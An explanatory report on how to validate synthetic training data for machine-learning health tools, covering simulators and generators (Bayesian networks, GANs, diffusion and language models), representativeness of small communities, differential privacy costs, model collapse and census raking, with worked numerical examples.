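# Validating synthetic training data for machine-learning health tools: representativeness across communities, and disclosure of code and data

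## What synthetic health data are and what has to be shown about them

Synthetic health data are computer-generated records of patients who do not exist. Developers use them to build and test health software when real records are scarce or privacy rules restrict access to them. Researchers at Mila, a machine-learning institute in Montreal, generated about 1.3 million such patients with coughs, sore throats and breathing trouble so that others could train symptom checkers, which ask a patient questions and suggest diseases that would explain the answers. In *DDXPlus* (2022), Fansi Tchango, Goel and colleagues describe one of these patients, a 79-year-old smoker with a stabbing pain in her chest and a collapsed lung. A program drew her age, disease and symptoms from tables of probabilities.

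Symptom checkers trained on these synthetic patients do very well on them. One model ranked the right disease first for 99.2% of the test patients, after about seven questions each. But the same program generated both the training and test patients, so this result doesn't show how well the model would do with real people. Fansi Tchango and colleagues warn against deploying any such model before someone has evaluated it rigorously and checked that it covers the population it will be used on. The records are still in use. *CLIMB* (2026), a benchmark for diagnosis through conversation, builds its cases from them.

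### Two ways to make a patient

The FDA, which regulates medicines and medical devices in the US, defines synthetic data in its glossary as data created artificially, "through statistical modeling, computer simulation" or similar means, to represent the structure and relationships of real patient data. The US Census Bureau's narrower definition covers only records that come from a statistical model of original data. *Synthetic data in health care* (Gonzales, Guruswamy and Smith, 2023) found that most of the literature refers to the Census Bureau's definition. The FDA's definition is more useful here because it covers both of the routes that developers follow.

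One way to make synthetic data starts from real patient records, called the seed data. A developer fits a statistical or machine-learning model, called the generator, to the seed data and then samples new records from the model. *Synthetic data as an enabler for machine learning applications in medicine* (Rajotte, Bergen and colleagues, 2022) explains that if the generator works properly, no synthetic record corresponds to any one patient.

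The other method needs no patient records. Someone writes a simulator, a program that generates people and events from stated rules, and uses published statistics as the seed data for those rules. Synthea, an open-source simulator, works this way. It creates residents to match census figures and runs each of them through a set of flow charts, one per condition. In the ear infection chart, a child has some chance of falling ill, depending on age, then visits a clinic, with some chance of receiving an antibiotic and some chance of receiving a painkiller. The Mila patients also fall into this category, since their disease rates came from a knowledge base compiled by Dialogue, a telemedicine company, from more than 20,000 medical papers.

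Mixtures are common, and some datasets are only partially synthetic, with invented values in the sensitive columns and real ones elsewhere. The two routes still fail differently, because a generator can at best reproduce what the seed records contain, while a simulator produces what its author specified.

Privacy is the usual reason for making synthetic health data. Rajotte and colleagues cite four attempts to get individual-level data from the researchers behind published studies, with success rates of 58%, 46%, 14% and 0%. A synthetic copy may be easier to share, though Susser, Schiff and colleagues point out in *Synthetic Health Data* (2024) that a generator can follow its seed data so closely that it reveals them. Another reason is scarcity. Medical images need experts to label them, and rare conditions supply few images. One team improved the detection of a rare kidney cancer by adding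 synthetic tissue images to the training set. When a disease is new, there are hardly any records to copy. *Predicting Infectiousness for Proactive Contact Tracing* (2020) describes how the team behind COVI, a Canadian contact-tracing app, trained its predictor of infection risk on simulated people.

### Training, testing and claiming a benefit

What a developer has to show depends on what the data are for.

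When synthetic data are used only to train a tool, the evidence that matters is how well the finished tool works on held-out real data, meaning real records used neither to make the synthetic data nor to train the tool. If the tool works on those records, the synthetic data can be quite odd without doing harm.

Testing demands more of synthetic data, because the synthetic patients are themselves the evidence, and the score will be inflated if they are easier for the tool to assess than real patients. *Synthetic data for development of AI as a medical device* (Reich, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) sets out the views of an expert group that the UK's medicines and devices regulator convened with a health-policy foundation, but it is not official guidance. The group calls testing on unseen real-world data the gold standard before a device reaches the market. It allows that a regulator may accept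 a synthetic test set if the manufacturer can justify it, but holds that in most cases the evidence should not be purely synthetic. A simpler use of synthetic data is to check whether software runs. *Innovative digital twin framework for early risk detection and personalized perinatal healthcare* used 500 women simulated with Synthea to check whether a monitoring system could process several streams of data without mixing up patients. It explicitly did not present the results as evidence of clinical validity, which seems the right way to report such a test.

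An efficacy claim is a claim that using the tool improves somebody's health. Accuracy is not enough to establish this, because a correct warning helps only if someone acts on it and the action works. A developer who supports the claim with simulated people therefore has to defend the simulated behaviour and treatment as well as the simulated patients. Evidence that a tool improves health is rare even for tools that use no synthetic data. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched public registries and the literature for every AI device that the FDA had authorised by December 2025. They could link 34 devices to a registered trial, and only three had results on outcomes such as death or readmission to hospital. Unpublished evaluations may exist, but nobody outside the companies can assess them.

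### Eight invented records

Suppose a region has two communities, North and South, and a developer wants to predict diabetes. The table shows eight real people and eight synthetic ones, all invented for this example. Each half of the table is a separate small population, so the real and synthetic people in the same row do not correspond to each other.

| Record | Real: community | Real: diabetes | Synthetic: community | Synthetic: diabetes |
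|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | North | no | North | no |
| 2 | North | no | North | no |
| 3 | North | no | North | yes |
| 4 | North | yes | North | yes |
| 5 | South | no | South | no |
| 6 | South | yes | South | no |
| 7 | South | yes | South | yes |
| 8 | South | yes | South | yes |

A marginal distribution gives the frequencies of one variable alone. In this example, the real and synthetic populations have the same marginals, since half of each lives in the North and half of each has diabetes. A joint distribution gives the frequencies of combinations of values, and here the two populations differ. In the real population, a quarter of Northerners and three quarters of Southerners have diabetes. In the synthetic population, half of the people in each region do.

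Suppose the eight records stand for a large population, and we train one tool on each half. The tool trained on real records predicts a risk of 25% for Northerners and 75% for Southerners, while the tool trained on synthetic records predicts 50% for everybody. Four standard measures describe how well each tool performs on the real population.

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the tool flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the tool does not flag. If both tools flag anyone whose predicted risk is above 50%, the first flags all Southerners, so its sensitivity and specificity are both 75%. The second flags nobody, so its sensitivity is 0% and its specificity is 100%.

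The AUC, or area under the curve, measures a tool's performance without requiring a choice of threshold. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate as the threshold varies. The area under it equals the chance that a random person with the condition gets a higher score than a random person without it, with ties counting half. The first tool has an AUC of 0.75 and the second has 0.5, which is what random guessing would give.

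Predicted risks are calibrated when they match how often the outcome occurs. In the FDA glossary's example, if a model gives patients a 20% probability of breast cancer, about 20 in every 100 of them should have it. The second tool is calibrated for the real population as a whole, because it predicts 50% and half the people are diabetic, but within the North its prediction is wrong by a factor of two.

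If the developer had tested both tools on the synthetic people, the worse one would have scored better. Both have an AUC of 0.5 there, but the tool that predicts 50% for everybody is perfectly calibrated in each community, while the better tool appears badly calibrated.

The Mila patients raise this very problem. Fansi Tchango and colleagues had only marginal distributions for age, sex and region, so they multiplied them:

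p(age, sex, region) = p(age) × p(sex) × p(region)

Doctors reviewed the assumption and found it reasonable for these diseases, but it means the program generates the same proportion of women at 85 as at 5, although women outlive men. The program also draws most symptoms independently of one another, given the disease, age and sex, so symptoms that tend to occur together in real patients will often appear separately in the synthetic ones.

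### From seed data to a health outcome

The path from seed data to any patient benefit has six stages: seed data, generator or simulator, synthetic population, trained tool, real users, and health outcome. A validator, meaning whoever has to judge whether the data are good enough for their intended use, needs to check every stage. Comparing each stage with the one before is not enough, because a stage that accurately reproduces an earlier error will pass the comparison.

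If seed data come from a hospital that one community rarely reaches, that community will be underrepresented in the data. A good generator will reproduce this gap, and a comparison of the synthetic and seed records will still show a close match. The gap may even widen, because a generator can overgeneralise and drop a small group altogether, as Rajotte and colleagues note.

A simulator can produce wrong results even when its seed data are sound. In *The validity of synthetic clinical data*, Chen, Chun and colleagues (2019) examined 1.2 million synthetic Massachusetts residents generated by Synthea. Their average age was 40, compared with 39.1 in the real state, and 51% were women, compared with 51.6%. About 31% of adults had high blood pressure, close to the national figure of 33.4%. But none of the synthetic residents with high blood pressure had it under control, compared with 74.5% of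 real patients. Of 409 admissions for a flare-up of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, 0.7% ended in death within 30 days, compared with 7% in reality. Counting admissions more loosely raised the synthetic figure to 5.7%, so coding may explain part of the gap. Chen and colleagues attributed the errors to Synthea's rules, which followed clinical guidelines and did not model doctors who depart from them. A validator who checked only age, sex and disease prevalence would have passed this 2019 version. *Analyzing Medical Research Results Based on Synthetic Data* reports that Synthea's developers had already found errors among its diabetic patients, including wrong prevalence by racial group.

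If a developer trains a tool on part of such a population and tests it on the rest, the tool does well because both parts contain the same wrong death rate. The 99.2% for the Mila patients has a further weakness, because the researchers discarded every simulated patient for whom Dialogue's own diagnostic program failed to list the true disease. Those patients were presumably among the most misleading.

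A health tool can perform worse among real users than it did in development. According to Abulibdeh and colleagues, the Epic Sepsis Model, which more than half of US hospitals had installed, missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospital patients. Its maker had trained it on real patients' data, so tools trained on real data carry this risk too, and synthetic training data add another possible cause of failure. Even a tool that is accurate among real users may not improve their health, and few developers test whether it does. Of the 34 registered trials, 28 used diagnostic accuracy or another substitute for patient benefit as their main measure.

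### Writing down who the tool is for

The target population is the people on whom the finished tool will be used. A community is any group among them whose health, behaviour or access to technology may differ, such as an ethnic, regional, age or income group. Developers have to specify both in writing before producing the data.

Synthetic data can be judged representative only once someone specifies the population they are meant to represent. The Mila patients follow the census of New York State, which is a fair choice for a tool meant for New Yorkers but a doubtful one for a tool meant for Quebec. Readers cannot tell from the records alone which tool the developer had in mind.

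A second, practical reason is that whoever generates the data also decides which fields the records contain. The demographic fields in the Mila records cover age, sex and region or recent travel, but not ethnicity or income, so nobody can use those records to test whether a symptom checker serves poorer patients as well as it serves richer ones.

Without a written statement of whom the tool is for, a developer who finds little data from a community can quietly decide that the tool was never meant for that community. Narrowing the intended population may be the honest course, but the tool's label then has to narrow too, and a dated statement makes the change visible.

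A usable statement might specify adults in one province who own a smartphone, during the next two winters, including people in remote settlements, people over 75 and speakers of each of four named languages. It would include the size of each community and the source of that figure. It would also list the intersectional subgroups that matter, which are defined by two or more attributes, such as older women in one ethnic group. Nobody can check every such subgroup, because five age bands, two sexes, six ethnic groups and four regions already make 240 combinations, and 10,000 records would leave an average of about 42 people in each. The developer therefore has to choose which subgroups to check, and the choice is more believable if it is made before the results are known.

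### Fidelity, utility and representativeness

Fidelity is how closely the statistical patterns of synthetic data match those of real data. Utility is how well the data serve a stated task, such as training a predictor that works on real patients. Representativeness is whether each community appears in the right proportion and with the right relations between its variables.

Terminology is not settled. Rajotte and colleagues treat utility as a narrow test of fidelity and use "diversity" to mean coverage of the original population. Researchers also disagree about which quality gets too much attention. Frayling, Pattinson and Oliver (2026), who interviewed 19 researchers for *What Are the Useful Characteristics of Synthetic Data?*, criticise a preoccupation with statistical fidelity. In *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026)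 object instead that most evaluations look only at how a model performs after training and neglect the data themselves. Both criticisms can be fair of different parts of the field, and a validator who checks only statistical fidelity or only model performance gets a partial answer.

Synthetic data can have high fidelity without being representative, because fidelity may be measured against a hospital's records rather than the target population. High average fidelity also doesn't guarantee a good match for each group. Susser and colleagues cite work in which the fidelity of a common generator's output differed across sociodemographic groups. Improving representativeness can also lower fidelity, since a developer who corrects a skewed seed dataset so that every community has its proper share deliberately makes the synthetic data less like the seed data.

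Fidelity does not guarantee utility either. The synthetic Massachusetts residents matched the state on age and sex but would have been useless for a study of blood-pressure control. Data can also be useful without being representative, as with the extra images of a rare kidney cancer.

A synthetic population can represent everyone correctly and still train a poor tool. Fansi Tchango and colleagues found that with realistic disease rates, the rarest of their 49 diseases would hardly have appeared. A model cannot learn a disease from a handful of cases, so they raised every rate below 10% to 10%. They also cut every rate above 100% to 100% (a rate of 200% means that people catch the disease twice a year on average). A disease that strikes one person in 10,000 becomes a thousand times more common in the data. This may well help a model to recognise the disease, but the model's risk percentages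 will be based on far too much rare disease, and someone has to correct them against real frequencies before a patient sees them.

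## Generating records from real patient data

The quality of a generator's records depends on how well it estimates the frequency of each combination of values in the seed data. With a perfect estimate, every community would look the same in the synthetic data as in the seed data. Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation*, trace imperfect estimates to two kinds of error. A model makes an approximation error when it is too simple to express a pattern, and an estimation error when it has too few records to learn it. Small communities suffer from both because they supply few records and, if their patterns differ from the majority's, the model mostly fits the majority's records.

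### Bayesian networks and sequential trees

A Bayesian network is a diagram of arrows between variables, with a table of probabilities for each variable. Suppose arrows run from age and community to diabetes. The diabetes table then holds one rate for each combination of age band and community, and the software fills it in by counting seed records. To create a patient, it draws an age and a community, looks up the matching rate, and draws diabetes from that. For variables x₁ to x_d:

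p(x₁, …, x_d) = p(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × p(x_d | parents of x_d)

A variable's parents are the variables with arrows into it. The formula for the Mila patients multiplied the frequencies of age, sex and region, so it is a network with no arrows between those three variables. A network with no arrow from community to diabetes produces the synthetic half of the North and South table.

The software usually chooses the arrows by searching for strong associations. It has to limit how many arrows point to each variable, because a variable with ten parents of five values each needs a table of nearly ten million rows, most of them empty. A relationship that holds only within 2% of the records hardly affects the overall fit, so the search tends to miss it.

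Andrey and colleagues measured the result on US census survey data covering nearly 490,000 people, with about ten times as many white people as black people. Their error measure is the total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences between real and synthetic frequencies), averaged over all pairs of columns and multiplied by 100. With at most two parents per variable, the error was 5.7 for white men and 15.6 for black men. When they fitted a separate network to each group, the errors fell to 3.4 and 4.5. A network of that size could therefore describe black men fairly well when it was fitted only to their data.

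Sequential trees build a record one column at a time. For each column, a decision tree sorts the seed records by the columns that come before it (over 60 or not, smoker or not) until each leaf holds a small set of similar patients. The software then finds the leaf that matches the new synthetic patient and picks a value at random from the real patients there. Because every value comes from a real patient, the method preserves rare values well, but an extreme laboratory result may identify the patient it came from. The trees also tend to group small communities with larger ones. If each leaf must hold at least 20 patients, a community of 15 never gets its own leaf, and some of its synthetic members' values come from patients outside the community. Other predictive models can replace the trees, as in Kamino, a system covered in *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2025).

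Trees can handle continuous variables directly, but most Bayesian networks need them cut into bins, and poorly chosen bins can seriously distort the data. Ponomareva and colleagues give the example of a capital gains column that runs from 0 to 100,000, in which 91% of the values are zero. With 100 equal-width bins, all the zeros fall in the bin from 0 to 1,000, and if the software converts each bin back to its midpoint, every zero becomes 500. A column of hospital costs with many zeros and a few huge bills would be distorted in the same way. Bins that each hold about the same number of people mostly avoid the problem.

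### Generative adversarial networks

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two neural networks. The generator network G turns a list of random numbers z into a record G(z). The discriminator D takes any record and returns a probability that it is real. Training looks for

min over G, max over D of: E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

Here x is a real record and E means the average, over real records in the first term and over random inputs in the second. In each round of training, the software first adjusts D to raise the sum, which pushes D(x) towards 1 and D(G(z)) towards 0. It then adjusts G to lower the sum, which is possible only if G produces records that D scores as more likely to be real. If training succeeds, G produces records that D cannot distinguish from real ones.

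Training often goes poorly. G appears only in the second term, which contains only generated records, so that term doesn't directly penalise G for never producing a certain kind of patient. G may end up producing only a few kinds of convincing record, a failure called mode collapse. *A Systematic Review on Synthetic Medical Images Generation* reports that this still occurs in many medical-image GANs, although researchers have proposed several loss functions and training strategies to reduce it.

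A GAN's training objective barely penalizes the generator for omitting a small community. With the best possible discriminator, the objective amounts to the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart the real and generated distributions are, which ranges from 0 to about 0.69. If a generator omits a community that makes up 1% of the records but reproduces the rest correctly, the divergence is only 0.0035. This is a concern for rare disease research, where GANs are the most widely adopted way of generating synthetic data, according to *Data Augmentation and Synthetic Data Generation in Rare Disease Research*.

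It is hard to predict which patient groups a generator will underrepresent. *MedEqualizer* (2025) fitted three GANs to the same intensive-care records and got three different demographic mixes. CTGAN produced far too few older white women who survived, while MedGAN produced enough or too many.

### Variational autoencoders and diffusion models

A variational autoencoder also has two networks, but they work together. An encoder maps each seed record to a small region of an abstract space with few dimensions, and a decoder turns points in that region back into a record. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises regions that differ greatly from a standard bell curve, so that after training the software can draw a random point from the bell curve and decode it into a new patient record.

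The decoder has to reconstruct every seed record, so leaving out a kind of patient directly increases its reconstruction error. The more usual failure is smoothing. The penalty makes the regions overlap, and where they overlap, the decoder's best output is a compromise between the patients there. If 30 patients from one community share a region with 3,000 from another, the compromise will look like the 3,000, and a blood pressure of 210 may come back as 180.

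Statisticians sometimes want this effect. Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI*, describe how mixed-effects models pull the estimate for a patient with a short or noisy history towards the population pattern. This is sensible when the aim is a stable estimate for one patient, but in a synthetic population it can erase the differences between communities that a validator needs to see.

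Diffusion models learn to remove noise. During training, the software takes a real record x₀, picks a random step t, and mixes in random noise u:

xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · u

The number aₜ falls from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last, so x₁ is almost the original record and the final x is almost pure noise. A neural network f receives the noisy record and the step number, and estimates the noise. Training minimises the average squared error of that estimate:

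E[ ‖u − f(xₜ, t)‖² ]

E is the average over seed records, steps and draws of noise, and the double bars denote the length of the difference. To create a patient, the software starts with pure noise and repeatedly uses f to remove a little of it. Adding bell-curve noise to a category such as blood group makes no sense, so versions for tables often swap categories at random and train the network to undo the swaps.

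This objective is more stable than training two networks against each other, and it covers every seed record. But a community with 1% of the records contributes about 1% of the average loss, so the network can be quite wrong about that community and still have a low loss. Developers can make this problem worse when they generate images. Many image generators have a guidance setting that pushes each image towards typical examples of the requested label. Stronger guidance gives cleaner but less varied images, so atypical presentations of a disease become rarer.

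### Language models as record generators

A large language model can produce a table row if the row is written as text. GReaT, an early system that Ponomareva and colleagues describe, converts each seed record into a string such as "Age is 54, Smoker is yes" and shuffles the order of the columns. It then fine-tunes a pretrained language model on these strings, raising the probability of each next token (a word or part of a word) given the ones before it. The developer samples new strings, converts them back into rows and discards any that don't fit the format. Because the column order is shuffled in training, the developer can start a string with any column, for example "Community is South", and let the model complete the rest.

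*A Scoping Review of Synthetic Data Generation by Language Models* (Rao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that 74.6% of 59 biomedical studies prompted a model without fine-tuning it, while 20.3% fine-tuned one. Most of the studies produced text, such as clinical notes, and only 13.6% produced tables.

Unlike other generators, the models in this family have already been trained on a large amount of text. GReaT produced better data when columns had meaningful names such as "Age" than when they had random ones, so it was evidently using what it had learned about age from that text. This prior training helps when there are few seed records, and it may prevent absurdities such as a twelve-year-old with a doctorate. It also introduces stereotypes, because where the seed data contain little about a community, the model fills the gap with whatever its training text associated with that community.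 The result can look entirely plausible. *FairTabGen* (Nagesh, Shakibhamedan and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to generate health tables from 99% less data than usual and reported that the distribution of racial groups in them was skewed.

Sampling settings can remove rare values from the output of even a well-trained model. Suppose the model has learned that five home languages have probabilities of 70%, 20%, 6%, 3% and 1%. A common setting, top-p sampling, keeps the most likely options until their total reaches a limit and drops the rest. With a limit of 95%, the last two languages never appear. Lowering the temperature makes rare values even less common by shifting probability to the likely options. At a temperature of 0.5, a yes-or-no condition with a probability of 1% appears in about one record in 10,000.

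Numbers are another weak point. Ponomareva and colleagues note that if the true value is 10.0, a model that writes 10.1 and a model that writes 19.0 each get one digit wrong, and standard training doesn't distinguish between the two errors. The difference matters a good deal for a potassium level. Some newer systems add a penalty for numerical distance from the true value.

### Making more records for a small community

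If a community has too few records, the obvious remedy is to make more. SMOTE, the standard method of oversampling by interpolation, does so without training any model. It takes a record xᵢ from the small group, picks one of its nearest neighbours xⱼ within that group (usually from the closest five), and creates a new record on the line between them:

x_new = xᵢ + λ(xⱼ − xᵢ), with λ drawn at random between 0 and 1

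If one patient is 60 with a blood pressure of 140 and another is 70 with a blood pressure of 160, λ = 0.3 gives a new patient aged 63 with a blood pressure of 146.

The new record always lies between two existing ones, so SMOTE cannot produce a patient more extreme than those in the seed data. It also makes the data less varied. Pairing patients at random would give the new records only two thirds of the original variance, and pairing neighbours reduces this loss but does not eliminate it. Categories such as blood group have no intermediate values, so one variant uses the most common category among the neighbours. Developers normally use SMOTE to add patients with a particular outcome, such as having the disease, so a new patient may fall halfway between members of two ethnic groups and resemble neither.

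In conditional generation, the generator takes a community label c as input and learns p(x | c), the distribution of records within each community. The developer can then request any number of records for each community. For images, the label can be a diagnosis or a phrase such as "right middle lobe consolidation", an example from *Exploring the potential of generative artificial intelligence in medical image synthesis*. *Critical Challenges and Guidelines in Evaluating Synthetic Tabular Data* (2025) lists balanced representation of demographic groups as a possible benefit of controlled generation.

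Conditioning corrects the proportions but adds no information about the community. Suppose the seed data contain 40 people from the South, ten of them with diabetes. The rate is 25%, but with so few people the true figure could easily be anywhere from 12% to 38%. If a conditional generator produces 10,000 Southerners, anyone who analyses them as if they were real will report a rate between 24% and 26%, which is falsely precise. This matters particularly for proposals to use such records as test data. *Enabling Granular Subgroup Level Model Evaluations by Generating Synthetic Medical Time Series* (2025) generates large subgroups of synthetic intensive-care patients where real test data are too few for reliable statistics, but the generator also has the least data to learn from in those subgroups.

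The main advantage of a conditional generator over SMOTE is that it can learn from other communities. If age affects blood pressure in much the same way everywhere, the generator can learn the relationship from the whole dataset and apply it in the South. If the relationship differs in the South, the generator may apply the wrong one. Training a separate model for each community, as in the census experiment, avoids that risk, but each model then learns only from its own community's data. In that experiment, separate networks with three parents per variable brought the synthetic records of black men much closer to the real ones. Yet an income predictor trained on those records did worse for black men than one trained on the shared network's output, so only tests on real people can show whether added records improve a tool.

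### Differential privacy and its unequal cost

A generator can memorise patients, so developers who share its output often want a formal guarantee. Differential privacy provides one by adding random noise to the process. A procedure M satisfies it if

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

for every pair of datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and every set S of possible outputs. M is the whole process of fitting and sampling. The number ε is the privacy budget, and smaller values mean more noise and more privacy. The number δ is a small allowance for failure, typically less than one divided by the number of people in the data. Leaving δ aside, ε = 1 means that including one patient's record can make any given output at most 2.7 times as likely. With ε = 10 the factor is 22,000. Ponomareva and colleagues call values below ten reasonable and values below one strong. They also warn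 that everything depends on what counts as one record. In a table of hospital visits, the basic guarantee protects a visit, and a patient with 20 visits gets much less protection.

The noise has to be large enough to hide any one person, and it doesn't shrink when the group is small. Suppose a developer measures 100 tables of counts and divides a privacy budget of ε = 1 equally among them. With the standard Laplace mechanism, the noise in every count has a standard deviation of about 141, which is 1.4% of the count for a group of 10,000 people but 141% for a group of 100.

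Better algorithms use the privacy budget more efficiently, but they can also miss patterns in small groups. AIM, one of the strongest algorithms for tabular data, starts with a crude model of the data and looks for the table of counts that the model gets most wrong. It measures that table with noise, refits the model, and repeats until the budget runs out. Its selection rule subtracts the expected noise from the size of the error. A pattern among 100 people can produce only a small error in the counts, so AIM may never measure it.

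When training a neural generator, the software usually limits how far each record can change the network, then adds noise to the combined change. Records from unusual patients tend to produce the largest changes, so the limit affects them most. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) summarises earlier work showing that noise in training reduces accuracy overall and disproportionately harms under-represented groups.

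Andrey and colleagues measured the cost for AIM on the census data, with a separate model for each group. These are their errors, on the scale used above:

| Group | Weak privacy (ε = 100) | Strong privacy (ε = 1) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 1.41 | 2.57 | 1.16 |
| White women | 1.54 | 2.82 | 1.28 |
| Black men | 2.92 | 8.12 | 5.20 |
| Black women | 2.63 | 8.51 | 5.88 |

Strong privacy reduced accuracy more than four times as much for black people as for white people. The loss was smaller in a predictor trained on the synthetic data. At ε = 1, its AUC (on a scale of 0 to 100) was 1.4 points lower for white men and 2.6 points lower for black men than that of a predictor trained on real data.

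Synthetic data can reproduce some groups worse than others even without privacy noise. When Andrey and colleagues fitted one AIM model to everybody without noise, the errors were 3.2 for white men and 12.0 for black men, a wider gap than under strong privacy. A developer who sees a small community badly reproduced should test the model without noise before attributing the errors to the privacy guarantee. These are survey data on income, so the gap may be larger or smaller in hospital records.

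*Robin Hood and Matthew Effects* (Ganev, Oprisanu and De Cristofaro, 2021) used about 50,000 discharge records from Texas hospitals and varied the share of patients of the less common sex. PrivBayes, a Bayesian network with added noise, made small groups larger. When noise pushes a small count below zero, PrivBayes resets it to zero, which removes some of the downward error and makes small counts grow on average. PATE-GAN, a private GAN, made small groups smaller and produced almost no records of the less common sex when its share was under 25%. Predictors trained on either kind of data tended to lose more accuracy for the smaller group. Private synthetic data can therefore include many records from a community even though those records are largely noise.

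### Training on generated data again and again

Synthetic records sometimes become seed data for the next generator. Even a generator that reproduces frequencies exactly will then lose rare cases by chance. Suppose three patients in 1,000 have a rare disease, and each new generator learns only from 1,000 records drawn from the last one. The first batch has a 5% chance of containing no patients with the disease, in which case later batches cannot contain any either. After four rounds, the chance that the disease has disappeared is about a third. Researchers call this loss model collapse, which is different from mode collapse in a single GAN.

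In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on real medical documents, used its output to train a fresh copy of the original model, and continued for four generations with no further real data. For chest radiology, they began with 216,307 reports. By the fourth generation, masses, nodules and fractures had disappeared from the sampled reports, while pneumonia and other common findings remained. In a separate set of 790 clinical notes, the number of distinct medical terms fell from 656 to 222.

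Simple checks of variety can miss the decline. When He and colleagues repeated the experiment with a larger model on 1,000 eye-clinic notes, the vocabulary more than tripled, but much of the growth came from irrelevant words. The terms that distinguish types of glaucoma fell by 78.5%.

The design is a worst case, since developers can keep the real data. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, make the same objection to research on model collapse in general. They found eight definitions of the term in use and argue that the most alarming predictions assume that developers delete all earlier data in every round. They still regard the loss of rare cases as a real threat, which can harm marginalised groups most. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) also proves that some models collapse even when the real data are kept and new data are added to them.

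He and colleagues found that mixing in real data and filtering for quality preserved diversity, while generating more synthetic text did not prevent collapse. *Who's afraid of synthetic data?* recommends capping the ratio of synthetic to real data and keeping a permanent set of real examples out of training. Both measures require knowing which records are real, which is becoming harder. He and colleagues report that 31.5% of US hospitals already use generative AI in their clinical work, and some of the text it drafts goes into patients' records.

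### Choosing a generator

The evidence is clearest when the developer needs differential privacy. Ponomareva and colleagues conclude that methods based on noisy counts, especially AIM, still beat neural generators on realistic tables. Private GANs have failed to preserve even the frequencies of values in single columns. A small language model trained from scratch beat AIM on two datasets built around complicated interactions between many columns, but lost to it on ordinary ones. Privately fine-tuning a large language model takes data from at least tens of thousands of people. If a table has only a few hundred possible rows, the developer doesn't need a model, because they can count every combination and add noise to each count.

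Without a formal privacy requirement the choice is more a matter of judgement, and the suggestions below are starting points.

| Seed data | Privacy need | First choice | Main risk for small communities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hundreds to a few thousand patients, mixed columns | No formal guarantee | Sequential trees | They merge with larger groups |
| Thousands of patients or more, mostly categories | Differential privacy | AIM or a similar method | Noise swamps their counts |
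| Tens of thousands of patients, many continuous columns | No formal guarantee | Diffusion model | The model fits them poorly |
| Images | No formal guarantee | Diffusion model | Atypical cases become rarer |
| Clinical notes, or tables with free text | No formal guarantee | Fine-tuned language model | Stereotypes fill the gaps |

Synthetic data generated without a formal privacy guarantee are unsuitable for publication, because sequential trees copy real values and any of the neural models may have memorised some patients. They can be used inside the hospital or shared with people who have already agreed to protect them.

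Training is partly random, so a single run is weak evidence for choosing a generator. Ganev and colleagues trained each generator ten times and drew ten datasets from each, and the results for small groups varied the most. A developer can do the same with two or three types of generator to see which communities' results change between runs. If a community has only 20 patients in the seed data, all of the generators will probably represent it badly, and the developer will have to find more patients or stop claiming that the tool covers that community.

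## Generating people and outcomes with a simulator

A developer who uses a simulator instead of patient records has to supply, as rules and numbers, everything the records would have contained. Developers usually start by building a population that matches the census. They then add rules for how people behave and fall ill, calibrate the simulator against real data, test how much the results depend on uncertain assumptions, and run the simulator many times to produce training data.

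### Fitting a population to census totals

Census offices publish totals for small areas, such as the number of people in each age band in a town, but seldom each resident's full record. Surveys provide full records, but usually for too few people or a much wider area. Iterative proportional fitting, also called raking, combines the two by reweighting the survey records until their weighted totals match the town's.

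Suppose a survey of 100 people recorded age and smartphone ownership, and we know the totals for a town of 1,000. The survey counts are the seed table.

| | Smartphone | No smartphone | Survey total | Town total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 60 | 40 | 10 | 50 | 600 |
| 60 or over | 30 | 20 | 50 | 400 |
| Town total | 700 | 300 | | 1,000 |

The software starts with age. It multiplies the top row by 12 (600 ÷ 50) and the second row by 8 (400 ÷ 50). That produces 720 smartphone owners, 20 too many, so it multiplies the smartphone column by 700/720 and the other column by 300/280. The age totals are now slightly off, at 595 and 405, so it adjusts the rows again. After a few rounds the changes become negligible.

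| Step | Under 60, phone | Under 60, no phone | 60 or over, phone | 60 or over, no phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 40 | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| Match ages | 480 | 120 | 240 | 160 |
| Match phones | 466.7 | 128.6 | 233.3 | 171.4 |
| Match ages again | 470.4 | 129.6 | 230.6 | 169.4 |
| Final result | 469.9 | 130.1 | 230.1 | 169.9 |

To create the synthetic town, the developer draws survey records at random with these weights until there are 1,000 people.

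The fitted table matches the town's totals, but the relation between age and phone ownership still comes from the survey. In the seed, the odds of owning a phone are 40 to 10 for younger people and 30 to 20 for older people, or 4 and 1.5. Their ratio, the odds ratio, is 2.67. In the final table the odds are 3.61 and 1.35, and the ratio is again 2.67. This always happens, because every step multiplies a whole row or a whole column. If r₁ and r₂ are the total multipliers for the rows and c₁ and c₂ those for the columns, they all cancel:

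(r₁c₁ · 40 × r₂c₂ · 20) / (r₁c₂ · 10 × r₂c₁ · 30) = (40 × 20) / (10 × 30) = 2.67

So matching census totals cannot correct a relation that is wrong for a community. Suppose the true odds ratio in this town is 10, because its older residents are much less likely to own phones than older people elsewhere. With the same totals, 171 of the 400 older residents would own a phone. The fitted population has 230, about a third more, but it still matches the town's totals, so a check against them would not reveal the error. A contact-tracing app tested on this population would seem to reach older people much better than it does.

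A developer can fix this only with data on the relation itself, such as a local table of phone ownership by age. *A Simulation of Ageing and Care Accessibility in Italian Inner Areas* (2025) fits survey records to census totals for each municipality and draws, for example, 500 older people per municipality. It also fits the records to some joint tables, which corrects the relations in those tables. The other relations still come from the survey, even for villages where nobody was surveyed.

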